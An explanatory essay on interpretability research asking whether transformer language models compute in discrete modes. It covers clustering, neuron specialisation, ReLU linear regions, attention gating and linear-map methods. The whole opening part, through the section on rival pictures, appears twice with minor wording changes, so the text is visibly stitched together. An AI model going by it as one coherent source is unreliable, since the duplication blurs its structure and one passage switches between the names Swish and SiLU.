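# Do transformers use discrete computational modes, and what evidence would decide it?

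## What would count as a discrete mode inside a transformer?

A transformer is a type of neural network that takes in a sequence of text fragments and assigns a probability to every fragment that could come next. Nearly all large language models are transformers. People who study them often say that a model enters a reasoning mode on a hard problem, a recall mode on a trivia question, or a refusal mode on a dangerous request. In the strict sense, a mode (or regime) is a region of a model's internal states within which it computes in one distinctive way. The discrete regimes hypothesis is that a transformer has only a few such regions, with abrupt changes between them and few states in between. If the hypothesis is false, the computation varies by degrees, and "reasoning mode" names either one end of a scale or a set of loosely related behaviors.

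Saying that a transformer has "modes" can mean at least four things, and it is easy to take evidence for one as evidence for another. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how transformers work.

### From text to prediction

Software first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, has vectors of 768 numbers and 12 layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives a now common description of how such layers work together. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which is the only channel between layers. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its own result back in, so at any depth the residual stream equals the original token vector plus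 the outputs of all earlier layers.

Attention heads and feed-forward networks read from and write to the residual stream. Attention heads move information between positions. A head working at one position gives a weight only to that position and each earlier one, then copies in a weighted mix of information from them. Feed-forward networks work on each position separately. Each network has thousands of neurons, and each neuron computes one number from the residual stream and writes back in proportion to that number. After the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding turns the residual stream at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

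Any internal vector that the model computes along the way is an activation. Researchers can intervene on an activation, which means changing it while the model runs and measuring what happens to the output. They can also read it through a lens, a map that translates an intermediate activation into scores over the vocabulary. One recent lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, rests on the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes that relates a small change in one activation to the resulting change in a later one. For layer $\ell$ the Jacobian lens uses

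$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and the average runs over positions $t$, over all positions $t'$ from $t$ onward, and over a thousand prompts. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then applying the unembedding yields the list of words that the activation tends to promote. A Jacobian at a single point describes how the model responds right there. If the slopes differ sharply from one region to another, their average may describe none of the regions well.

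### Four claims that share a word

Suppose a model reads "The bakery sold 36 loaves in the morning and 59 in the afternoon. 36 + 59 =". When the text switches from prose to arithmetic, does the model also switch modes?

The text certainly changed from one kind to another, but that is visible without examining the model's internals, and it would be equally true if the model processed every token in the same way. Some kinds of text even have labels. "Hybrid thinking" models such as Qwen3, for example, have a "thinking mode" and a "non-thinking mode", which the user selects by adding a control token to the prompt.

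A stronger claim is that activations form clusters, with the states for arithmetic separate from the states for prose. They may, but a difference in the kind of text does not guarantee separate clusters. Kerce (2026), in *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, sorted the activations from one layer of a small custom-built transformer into clusters and found that they followed token type, with punctuation in one, function words in another and verbs in a third. If so, the bakery sentence would switch clusters at almost every word. Kerce then sorted predictions by how the model had processed them, for example by how early the prediction settled and which attention heads were active. The agreement between the two sortings was 0.008, on an index where 0 means chance and 1 means identity. The exact figure should not be given much weight, because the model was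 tiny and Kerce chose the processing features, but this is a clear case of clusters that do not match ways of computing.

A successful classifier doesn't establish that clusters exist either. In *Decodable But Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) trained a linear classifier to tell from a model's activations which of four academic subject areas a question belonged to, and it was right more than 85% of the time. But a linear classifier needs only a boundary, and can sort days into warmer and cooler than 15 degrees even though temperature has no gap at 15. In their pilot run with full multiple-choice prompts, activations at the final token grouped by the answer letter the model was about to give, and hardly at all by subject.

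Next comes the claim that activations move by different rules at different times. Clusters do not imply this either. Let $x_t$ be the activation at token $t$ and $u_t$ the new token's contribution, and suppose one linear rule holds throughout:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t$$

Digits and plus signs supply different values of $u_t$ from ordinary words, so $x_t$ moves into a different part of the space once the sum begins. An observer would find two clusters even though $A$ and $B$ never changed. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) instead examined the errors left by a single linear rule. These errors bunched around several sizes, which motivated a statistical model that switches between rules. Bunched errors suggest switching, but they can also arise when the fitted rule leaves out inputs that fall into distinct types.

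The last claim is that a model uses different components in different contexts, say one set of neurons for sentences and another for sums. A change of rule doesn't require a change of components, since a single neuron that outputs zero below a threshold and rises steadily above it follows two rules. A model can also use shared components when both the text and the shape of its representation are specific to one topic. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how the language model Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month falls six months after August. They found that it adds the numbers in ordinary base 10 (six plus August makes 14) and then converts 14 to February, using an addition mechanism it shares across tasks. It does this even though its activations lay out the months in a circle, which might suggest that it answers by moving round the circle.

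There is good evidence that components specialise in some cases. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied 46 tasks from four domains (language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning) in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task they built pairs of nearly identical prompts with different right answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and estimated how much each neuron contributed to the difference in the output. Among the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, overlap averaged 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains. When they replaced the activations of one task's top neurons, accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5 points on tasks in other domains.

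Armstrong and colleagues found much stronger specialisation between languages than between academic subjects. Switching off the 2% of neurons most selective for Chinese in Mistral-7B raised the model's prediction error by 8.58 nats (a logarithmic unit of surprise) on Chinese and by 0.013 on English. But none of the 939,008 neurons across three models had more than 60% of its activity in a single subject area, even though the classifier could tell the subjects apart. These results do not contradict those of Han and colleagues, because the studies used different methods. Armstrong and colleagues selected neurons by how strongly they fire, in models of at most 7 billion parameters, while Han and colleagues selected them by how much they change the answer, in much larger models and over different task groupings. The meaning of "different components" evidently depends on the measure used.

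A model can also use the same component for visibly different kinds of text. When Armstrong and colleagues switched off the neurons selective for computer code, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems in plain English, fell by 16 to 24 points more than under a random mask of the same size. The random masks changed accuracy by 5 to 8 points, in one model upward, so the measurements are noisy, but the effect of the code neurons was larger than this noise in all three models. A model solving the bakery problem would probably use "code" neurons while the problem was still in words, before any plus sign appeared.

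The discrete regimes hypothesis remains open even if a model has specialised components. Han and colleagues found language neurons in both early and later layers, and reasoning neurons mostly in the middle and late layers. They interpret this pattern as parsing first and solving afterwards. If they are right, both sets of neurons work in series within a single pass over the bakery text, and the model is not in one mode or the other. The tasks were also clean examples of their domains. None of the texts shifted gradually from one domain to another, so the results don't show whether the model's computation would change abruptly or gradually.

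### Working criteria

Five requirements seem reasonable for calling a set of regimes discrete, and a serious claim should meet all of them.

There should be few regimes, and their number should stay roughly the same as the analysis gets finer. Most sorting methods don't ensure this, because they return as many groups as the analyst requests. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted the neurons of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model by function into 10, 15 and 20 modules. A large module for algorithmic programming in the 10-module version had split into narrower ones in the 20-module version, including one for code analysis and debugging. These modules are groups of neurons, not regions of states, but regions can split in the same way. If the count keeps rising, that suggests a hierarchy of ever finer distinctions with no natural stopping point.

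If a transformer has discrete modes, few of its internal states should fall between them. If researchers draw a line from the typical arithmetic state to the typical prose state and mark where real activations fall along it, they should find two clusters with few points between them. A labelled switch in the prompt need not produce a clean switch in behaviour. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, compared Qwen3-8B in its no-think setting with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model that has no thinking mode. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the no-think answers averaged 958 tokens against 703 for the comparison model, and they contained 646 reflection words such as "wait" and "hmm" against none. In think mode, Qwen3-8B averaged 4,384 tokens and used 83,703 reflection words, so the no-think setting greatly reduces this behaviour but doesn't eliminate it. *Path-Lock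 Expert* (2026) calls the result "a softened form of thinking". These findings concern outputs and don't show that the activations are intermediate, because a model that alternates between two distinct internal states can also produce a blended output. The amount of reflection that remains in no-think answers also depends on training. A revised recipe from Wang and colleagues cut the reflection words in those answers on MATH500 from 5,917 to 522.

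A change of mode should be abrupt relative to its cause. Activations always jump from one token to the next because text arrives in discrete tokens, so a jump at the first plus sign is weak evidence of a mode change. A better test is to move an activation from one supposed mode to the other in small equal steps and check whether the model's behaviour changes in proportion or all at once.

A regime should persist beyond the token that triggered it and cover a stretch of text. Otherwise it is only a reaction to that token. The token-type clusters in Kerce's small model don't meet this criterion, because verbs and punctuation alternate within every sentence.

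The most important requirement is that the regimes differ in how they turn inputs into outputs. Changing 36 to 37 after the full stop in the bakery text should move the predicted sum by one, whereas the same change in "sold 36 loaves" should barely affect the words that follow. In terms of the Jacobian, the slopes should be nearly constant within a regime and clearly different between regimes. This requirement is not enough on its own, because any nonlinear function has slopes that vary somewhere. Without it, however, a set of clusters shows only how the texts the model has read differ.

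### Two rival pictures

A transformer's computation might vary smoothly along a few dimensions rather than switch between discrete modes. These dimensions could include how mathematical the context is, how formal it is, and perhaps how much step-by-step work the answer needs. Smooth variation can easily produce data that look discrete. Most training documents are either plainly prose or plainly code, so a scatter plot of the model's internal states would show two clumps even if the model could also work in the states between them. The absence of intermediate states in natural text is therefore weaker evidence for discrete modes than it looks, and researchers need to test the model on inputs designed to produce those states.

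The other rival does away with a global state. Many researchers describe an activation as a sum of features, each a direction in the space that stands for some property of the context:

$$h \approx a_1 f_1 + a_2 f_2 + \dots + a_n f_n$$

with most of the weights $a_i$ equal to zero at any moment. The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a small selection of directions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports work that extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, including one that responds to errors in code. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) used a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features, of which some 41 were active at a time on average. The number of ways to choose 41 features from 16,000 has more than a hundred digits. Each feature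 might switch on sharply, and there would still be nothing in the model worth calling its mode, in the way that a city full of light switches has no overall setting.

This rival and the discrete regimes hypothesis can shade into each other, and the point where they meet seems to me the crux.

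## What would count as a discrete mode inside a transformer?

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of text fragments and assigns a probability to each possible next fragment. Nearly all large language models are transformers. People who study them often say that a model enters a reasoning mode on a hard problem, a recall mode on a trivia question, or a refusal mode on a dangerous request. In the strict sense, a mode, or regime, is a region of a model's internal states within which it computes in one distinctive way. The discrete regimes hypothesis is that a transformer has only a few such regions, with abrupt changes between them and few states in between. If the hypothesis is false, the computation varies by degrees, and "reasoning mode" names either one end of a scale or a set of loosely related behaviors.

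Saying that a transformer has "modes" can mean at least four different things, and it is easy to take evidence for one as evidence for another. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how a transformer works.

### From text to prediction

Software first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, has vectors of 768 numbers and 12 layers of processing. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives a now common description of those layers. Each token position has a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its result back in, which is the only way layers pass information to one another. The residual stream at any depth therefore equals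 the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers.

Two kinds of component read from and write to the residual stream. Attention heads move information between positions. A head working at one position gives weights only to that position and earlier ones, and copies in a weighted mix of information from them. Feed-forward networks work on each position separately. They contain thousands of neurons, each of which computes one number from the residual stream and writes back in proportion to it. After the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding turns the residual stream at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

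Any internal vector that the model computes along the way is an activation. Researchers can intervene on an activation, which means changing it while the model runs and measuring what happens to the output. They can also read it through a lens, a map that translates an intermediate activation into scores over the vocabulary. One recent lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, rests on the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes that relates a small change in one activation to the resulting change in a later one. For layer $\ell$ the Jacobian lens uses

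$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and the average runs over positions $t$, over all positions $t'$ from $t$ onward, and over a thousand prompts. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then applying the unembedding yields the list of words that the activation tends to promote. A Jacobian at a single point describes how the model responds right there. If the slopes differ sharply from one region to another, their average may describe none of the regions well.

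### Four claims that share a word

Suppose a model reads "The bakery sold 36 loaves in the morning and 59 in the afternoon. 36 + 59 =". The text switches from prose to arithmetic partway through. Did the model also switch modes?

The text changed from one kind to another. That is visible without examining the model's internals, and it would be equally true if the model processed every token in the same way. Some kinds of text are also labeled. "Hybrid thinking" models such as Qwen3 have a thinking mode and a non-thinking mode, which the user selects by adding a control token to the prompt.

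A stronger claim is that activations form clusters, with the states for arithmetic separate from the states for prose. Different kinds of text may form separate clusters, but they don't have to. Kerce (2026), in *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, sorted the activations from one layer of a small custom-built transformer into clusters and found that the clusters followed token type: punctuation in one, function words in another, verbs in a third. If so, the bakery sentence would switch clusters at almost every word. Kerce also sorted predictions by how the model had processed them, using features such as how early the prediction settled and which attention heads were active. The agreement between the two sortings was 0.008, on an index where 0 means chance and 1 means identity. The model was tiny and the researcher chose the processing features, so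 the exact figure deserves little weight, but the result is a clear case of clusters that do not correspond to ways of computing.

A successful classifier doesn't establish clusters either. In *Decodable But Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) trained a simple linear classifier on a model's activations to identify which of four academic subject areas a question belonged to, and it was right more than 85% of the time. A linear classifier needs only a boundary, so it can accurately sort days into warmer and cooler than 15 degrees even though temperature has no gap at 15. In a pilot run with full multiple-choice prompts, they found that activations at the final token grouped by the answer letter the model was about to give rather than by the content of the question.

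Next comes the claim that activations move by different rules at different times. Clusters do not imply this either. Let $x_t$ be the activation at token $t$ and $u_t$ the new token's contribution, and suppose one linear rule holds throughout:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t$$

Digits and plus signs supply different values of $u_t$ from ordinary words, so $x_t$ moves into a different part of the space once the sum begins. This would produce two clusters even though $A$ and $B$ never changed. In *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025), a single linear rule left errors that bunched around several sizes, which motivated a statistical model that switches between rules. Bunched errors suggest switching, but they can also arise when the fitted rule leaves out inputs that fall into distinct groups.

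The last claim is that the model uses different components in different contexts, such as one set of neurons for sentences and another for sums. A model can change rules without changing components. For example, a single neuron follows two rules if its output is zero below a threshold and rises steadily above it. A model can also use the same components for tasks that seem to call for different ones. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examined how the language model Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month falls six months after August. The model adds the numbers in ordinary base 10 (six plus eight, for the eighth month, makes 14) and then converts 14 to February. It does this with an addition mechanism it shares across tasks, even though its activations lay out the months in a circle, which might suggest a month-specific method of moving round the circle.

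There is good evidence that components specialise in some cases. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied 46 tasks in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task they built pairs of nearly identical prompts with different right answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and estimated how much each neuron contributed to the difference in the output. The top 0.1% of neurons for each task overlapped by 12.9% on average between tasks in the same domain (language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning or social reasoning) and by 3.0% between tasks in different domains. Replacing the activations of one task's top neurons lowered accuracy on other tasks in its domain by an average of 25.9 points, and on tasks in other domains by 2.5 points.

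Armstrong and colleagues found extreme specialisation between languages but not between academic subjects. In Mistral-7B, they switched off the 2% of neurons most selective for Chinese and, for comparison, a random set of the same size. Switching off the selective neurons raised prediction error on Chinese by 8.58 nats (a logarithmic unit of surprise) more than switching off the random set did, and on English by only 0.013 nats more. For academic subjects, none of the 939,008 neurons across three models had more than 60% of its activity in a single subject area, even though the classifier could tell the subjects apart. This need not contradict the 46-task study. Armstrong and colleagues selected neurons by how strongly they fire, in models of at most 7 billion parameters, while Han and colleagues selected them by how much they change the answer, in much larger models and over different task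 groupings. But the meaning of "different components" evidently depends on the measure used.

The same components can also be used for visibly different kinds of text. Switching off the neurons selective for computer code lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems in plain English, by 16 to 24 points more than a random mask did. Random masks alone changed accuracy by 5 to 8 points, and in one model raised it, so the results are noisy, but the effect of the code neurons was larger than the noise in all three models. A model solving the bakery problem in words would probably use "code" neurons before any plus sign appeared.

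Finding specialised components does not settle whether a model has discrete regimes. The language neurons that Han and colleagues identified appear in early layers as well as later ones, while the reasoning neurons are mostly in the middle and late layers. The researchers interpret this as the model parsing the problem first and solving it afterwards. If so, both sets work in sequence within a single pass over the bakery text, and it would be odd to say that the model is in a language mode or an arithmetic mode. The tasks were also clean examples of their domains. Without texts that move gradually from one domain to another, the study cannot show whether the model's computation changes abruptly or gradually between them.

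### Working criteria

It seems reasonable to require that a set of regimes meet all five of the following requirements to count as discrete.

There should be few regimes, and their number should stay roughly the same under closer analysis. This requirement matters because many sorting methods return as many groups as the analyst requests. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted the neurons of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model into 10, 15 and 20 modules by function. A large module for algorithmic programming in the 10-module version had split into narrower ones in the 20-module version, including one for code analysis and debugging. These modules are groups of neurons, but regions of states can split in the same way. A count that keeps rising suggests that the distinctions get finer with no natural place to stop.

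If a transformer has discrete modes, few of its states should be intermediate. If researchers draw a line from the typical arithmetic state to the typical prose state and mark where real activations fall along it, they should find two clusters with few points between them. Calling a setting a mode doesn't show that it is discrete. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen3-8B in its no-think setting with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has no thinking mode. On MATH500, a set of maths problems, the no-think answers averaged 958 tokens against 703 for the comparison model, and they contained 646 reflection words such as "wait" and "hmm" against none. In think mode, Qwen3-8B used far more of both, with 4,384 tokens and 83,703 reflection words, but the no-think answers still showed some of the same behaviour. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) describes no-think mode as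 "a softened form of thinking". These results concern outputs, and a model that alternates between two distinct internal states can also produce a blended output, so the activations need not be intermediate. The results do show that a labelled switch in the prompt can fail to produce a clean switch in behaviour. Training also affects how much thinking behaviour remains in no-think answers. A revised recipe from Wang and colleagues cut the reflection words in no-think answers on MATH500 from 5,917 to 522.

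A switch between discrete modes should be abrupt even when its cause changes gradually. Text arrives one token at a time, so activations always jump between tokens, and a jump at the first plus sign, for example, is weak evidence of a mode switch. A better test is to move an activation from one supposed mode to the other in small, equal steps and check whether the output changes in proportion to the steps or all at once.

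A mode should persist over a stretch of text after the token that triggered it. Otherwise, it is only a reaction to that token. Clusters that follow token type don't meet this criterion, because types such as verbs and punctuation alternate within a sentence.

Most important, the regimes should differ in how they turn inputs into outputs. Changing 36 to 37 after the full stop in the bakery text should move the predicted sum by one, whereas the same change in "sold 36 loaves" should barely affect the next few words. The Jacobian should therefore be nearly constant within a regime and clearly different between regimes. This requirement is not sufficient on its own, because the Jacobian of any nonlinear function varies somewhere. It is still necessary, because clusters that don't meet it only show differences in what the model has read.

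### Two rival pictures

An alternative to discrete modes is that the computation varies smoothly along a few dimensions, such as how mathematical the context is, how formal it is, and perhaps how much step-by-step work the answer needs. Continuous variation can easily produce data that look discrete. If most documents are plainly prose or plainly code, the model will usually be near one end of a dimension, and a scatter plot will show two clumps, even though the model could also work at intermediate values that ordinary text seldom produces. The absence of intermediate states in natural text is therefore weaker evidence for discrete modes than it appears, and researchers need to deliberately put the model in intermediate states.

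The other rival does away with a global state. Many researchers describe an activation as a sum of features, each a direction in the space that stands for some property of the context:

$$h \approx a_1 f_1 + a_2 f_2 + \dots + a_n f_n$$

with most of the weights $a_i$ equal to zero at any moment. The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a small selection of directions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports work that extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, including one that responds to errors in code. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) used a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features, of which some 41 were active at a time on average. The number of ways to choose 41 features from 16,000 has more than a hundred digits. Each feature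 might switch on sharply, and there would still be nothing in the model worth calling its mode, in the way that a city full of light switches has no overall setting.

The two views agree if features switch together. If hundreds of arithmetic features turned on together whenever the prose features turned off, that group would amount to a regime. *The Geometry of Concepts* found some grouping of this kind. Features that fire in the same documents fell into two large sets, one active on code and maths and the other on English text, and the sets occupied different parts of feature space. But co-occurrence across whole documents is too coarse to show whether the maths set turns on all at once at the first digit or a few features at a time.

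### What the architecture allows a mode to be

After training, the weights are fixed, so the later layers always compute the same function. In GPT-2 small, for example, a text can affect layers 7 to 12 only through the residual stream at layer 6, taken across all positions. No separate register holds the current mode, so a mode can only be a region of this full state where the function behaves distinctively.

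A single formula can produce either a gradual change or a nearly abrupt one. The function $\tanh(kx)$ rises gently from −1 to 1 when $k = 1$, but when $k = 100$ it is steep enough to act as a switch for most practical purposes. Apart from the hard routing in some designs, most current transformers consist of smooth functions, so they have no literal jumps. A change in them therefore counts as "abrupt" if it happens over a distance that is short compared with the usual distance between states.

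The words "full state" also matter because later attention heads read from earlier positions, so the vector at the final position does not determine the output on its own. In an activation swap, an experimenter replaces an activation from one text with the activation from another. If the swap covers only one position, the other positions still carry activations from the original text. So if the behaviour doesn't change, the swap may have transferred only part of the regime.

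The other constraint is that the text so far determines every activation at each step. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) formally describes a step as a map from the current token sequence to activations, after which the sequence grows by one token. Chance enters only through the choice of that token. Software usually stores some vectors from earlier positions to save time, but a fresh run on the same text would produce the same ones.

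A mode may persist only because of the text in the context. Once a model has written "let me check this step by step", attention heads can read that phrase at every later token. A control token in the prompt works the same way. The mode could still be real, since the computation at each token might land in the same distinctive region, but a long run of similar behaviour is no evidence that anything inside the model maintains it.

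Kelly, in *Compression, Dynamics, and Control in Large Language Models*, proposes a measurement to separate the explanations, so far without data. An experimenter steers the model by adding a vector to the residual stream, and finds the smallest vector that pushes the model into a mode ($R_{\text{in}}$) and the smallest that pushes it out ($R_{\text{out}}$). The ratio $A = R_{\text{out}}/R_{\text{in}}$ and the manner of leaving should then differ between four accounts:

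| What keeps the mode going | Expected ratio | How the model leaves the mode |
|---|---|---|
| The existing text makes similar text likely | $A$ near 1 | Smoothly |
| Training reinforced entry more than exit | $A$ above 1, only for modes such as refusal | Smoothly, with more resistance |
| Each new token in the mode reinforces the next | $A$ above 1 | By gradual decay |
| The internal states have a stable basin | $A$ above 1 for all kinds of mode | Suddenly, past a threshold |

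Kelly gives most weight to another sign of a basin, path dependence, which means that resistance to leaving a mode varies with how the model entered it, even when the context is the same. Taken literally, this cannot happen in an undisturbed transformer, because the same text yields the same activations. It could happen after an intervention. Suppose an experimenter alters the activations at one position, stops, and then forces the model to continue with exactly the tokens it would have written anyway. The altered vectors remain stored and later attention heads keep reading them, so any lasting effect does not come from the text.

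## Does the architecture already contain switches?

A transformer's neurons and attention heads can act as switches, and so can the routers that some models use to choose which feed-forward networks to run. To produce discrete computational modes, these parts would have to switch together and settle into only a few overall combinations, which the architecture doesn't guarantee.

### Neurons

The simplest switch is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), a neuron that outputs zero when its input is negative and passes the input on unchanged when it is positive. Suppose a network has two inputs and two ReLUs, and computes

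$$y = \max(0, x_1) + 2\max(0, x_2)$$

Each neuron is either on or off, so the inputs fall into four regions with a different linear rule in each:

| | $x_2$ negative | $x_2$ positive |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ negative | $y = 0$ | $y = 2x_2$ |
| $x_1$ positive | $y = x_1$ | $y = x_1 + 2x_2$ |

The output is continuous at the borders. When $x_1$ rises through zero, the first neuron's contribution grows from zero, so only the slope changes.

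A third neuron draws a third line across the plane, and three lines cut a plane into at most seven regions. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) gives the general formula. A layer of $n$ ReLUs reading $d$ inputs has at most

$$\sum_{j=0}^{d} \binom{n}{j}$$

regions. Each feed-forward network in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons and reads a vector of 768 numbers. If those neurons were ReLUs, the formula would give a number with more than 700 digits for a single layer. A layer with random weights almost always reaches this maximum. Depth adds less than one might expect. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) proves that the average number of regions in a random network has an upper bound that does not depend on depth, although a deep network can in principle have many more regions than a shallow one with the same number of neurons.

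There are far too many of these regions for each one to be a regime, and crossing a border between them usually switches only one neuron out of thousands. A regime would have to be a large group of regions with nearly the same linear rule, and many neurons would have to switch at its border.

One way to group the regions is by the token they lead to. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Ma and Wolfinger, 2026) starts from the last layer, where each vocabulary token has a cell containing the activations that give it the highest score. Traced back through the layers, each cell splits into more and more linear regions, which form a tree. An activation stays in one tree as it moves up the layers unless attention to other tokens moves it to another. But the trees sort activations by their output, with one tree for every token in the vocabulary. If 36 becomes 37 in the bakery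 sum, the answer changes from 95 to 96 and the activation ends in a different cell, although the model may have added the numbers in the same way.

The trees are also exact only for piecewise-linear neurons, and many current models use smoother ones. A common choice is Swish, which multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1:

$$\text{Swish}(x) = x \cdot \text{sigmoid}(x)$$

The slope of SiLU is about −0.03 at $x = -5$, 0.5 at $x = 0$ and 1.03 at $x = 5$. SiLU behaves much like a ReLU far from zero, but its slope changes gradually near zero. A network that uses it therefore lacks the exact linear regions that can be counted in a ReLU network, though a large enough change in the input can still turn a neuron on or off.

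### Attention

An attention head scores the tokens it can read from, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. With only two tokens, the weight on the higher-scoring one depends on the gap $g$ between the scores:

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g}}$$

| Gap between scores | Weight on the higher-scoring token | Change in weight per unit of gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
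| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.10 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 |

At a gap of 10, the head in effect reads from a single token, and small changes in the scores no longer matter. *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* (2026) analyses the limit in which every gap becomes infinitely large. Attention then divides the space into cells, and the head reads from one token in each. The maximum number of linear regions in the whole model grows roughly as the number of tokens raised to the power of the total number of heads. For a model with 12 heads in each of 12 layers and a text of 1,000 tokens, that is on the order of $10^{432}$. Hard attention therefore creates far too many borders, which is the same problem ReLUs have.

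Moving one head's attention entirely from one token to another is also a modest change in how the model computes. The head applies the same matrices whether it attends to "36" or "59", although the different information it passes on may turn later neurons on or off.

Do and Thai (2026), in *A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers*, separate these effects in the Jacobian of an attention head. A small change to a token's vector can alter the information that the head copies while the weights stay fixed, which they call value transport. It can also alter the weights, which they call gating. The part of gating that comes from a change in the token doing the reading is

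$$J_{\text{query}} = W_{VO}\,\Sigma\,W_{QK}^{\top}$$

where $W_{QK}$ determines the scores, $W_{VO}$ transforms the copied information, and $\Sigma$ is the weighted covariance of the vectors that the head reads from. For two vectors $a$ and $b$, the covariance is $w(1-w)(a-b)(a-b)^{\top}$. The factor $w(1-w)$ is the last column of the table, so this kind of gating is strongest at a tie and nearly vanishes once the head has made its choice. It also vanishes if the two tokens carry the same information, because it then makes no difference which one the head reads.

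Do and Thai use the phrase "regime switch" for something quite different from a change of mode. In their sense, a direction $v$ switches if a small change along it would shrink under value transport alone but grows under full attention:

$$\lVert J_{\text{transport}}\,v \rVert < \lVert v \rVert \quad \text{and} \quad \lVert J_{\text{full}}\,v \rVert > \lVert v \rVert$$

At one point in layer 23 of GPT-2 Medium, researchers found a 47-dimensional subspace in which every direction switches. They also found switching subspaces in three other models, using two prompts per model. They compared two calculations for the same activation in the same context, one of them with the attention weights artificially frozen. The result shows that gating strongly affects local sensitivity, but it doesn't show that arithmetic and prose have different Jacobians.

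### A linear map for every input

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) reports that, for a given input text, a set of matrices, one per token, reproduces the model's final output vector with a relative error below $10^{-13}$. This sounds closer to discrete regimes, and it holds for several model families, including Qwen 3 at 14 billion parameters.

The method works because each operation in these models has the form $A(x) \cdot x$, where the multiplier $A(x)$ depends on the input. Golden runs the model once and freezes every multiplier at the value it took, which leaves only linear operations. For Swish at $x = 2$, the multiplier is 0.881, and the frozen rule gives the exact output, 1.762. At $x = 3$ the same rule gives 2.642, but the true value is 2.858. Because the rule is exact at the original input but wrong nearby, Golden calls the models "pointwise linear"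 and says explicitly that they are not piecewise linear. An earlier version of the paper, titled *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, also limits the match to the exact input, although its title is easy to misread as a claim about regions.

Finding a linear map for each input is not evidence of discrete regimes, because one always exists. For any nonzero input vector $x$ and any output $y$, the matrix $yx^{\top}/\lVert x \rVert^2$ maps $x$ to $y$. Golden's matrices are more informative because they come from the model's own components, but they change with every input, which alone does not show that the model has a few regimes. They would support discrete regimes if matrices from thousands of different texts fell into a few groups. Golden suggests computing them across large datasets, but has so far analysed only a limited range of examples.

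Any such grouping would have to separate the rule the model applies from the content of the text. In a pilot experiment, Golden computed a matrix from the phrase "The Golden Gate" and blended its output into an intermediate layer while Qwen 3 8B processed "Here is a painting of the". The model continued with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". The matrix evidently contained information about the subject of its original text, so two matrices could differ greatly even if the model had processed both texts in the same way.

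The frozen matrices also differ from the ordinary Jacobian. At $x = 2$, the frozen multiplier is 0.881, but the slope of Swish is 1.09 because changing $x$ also changes the multiplier. Testing whether the model responds differently in different regimes requires the ordinary slopes.

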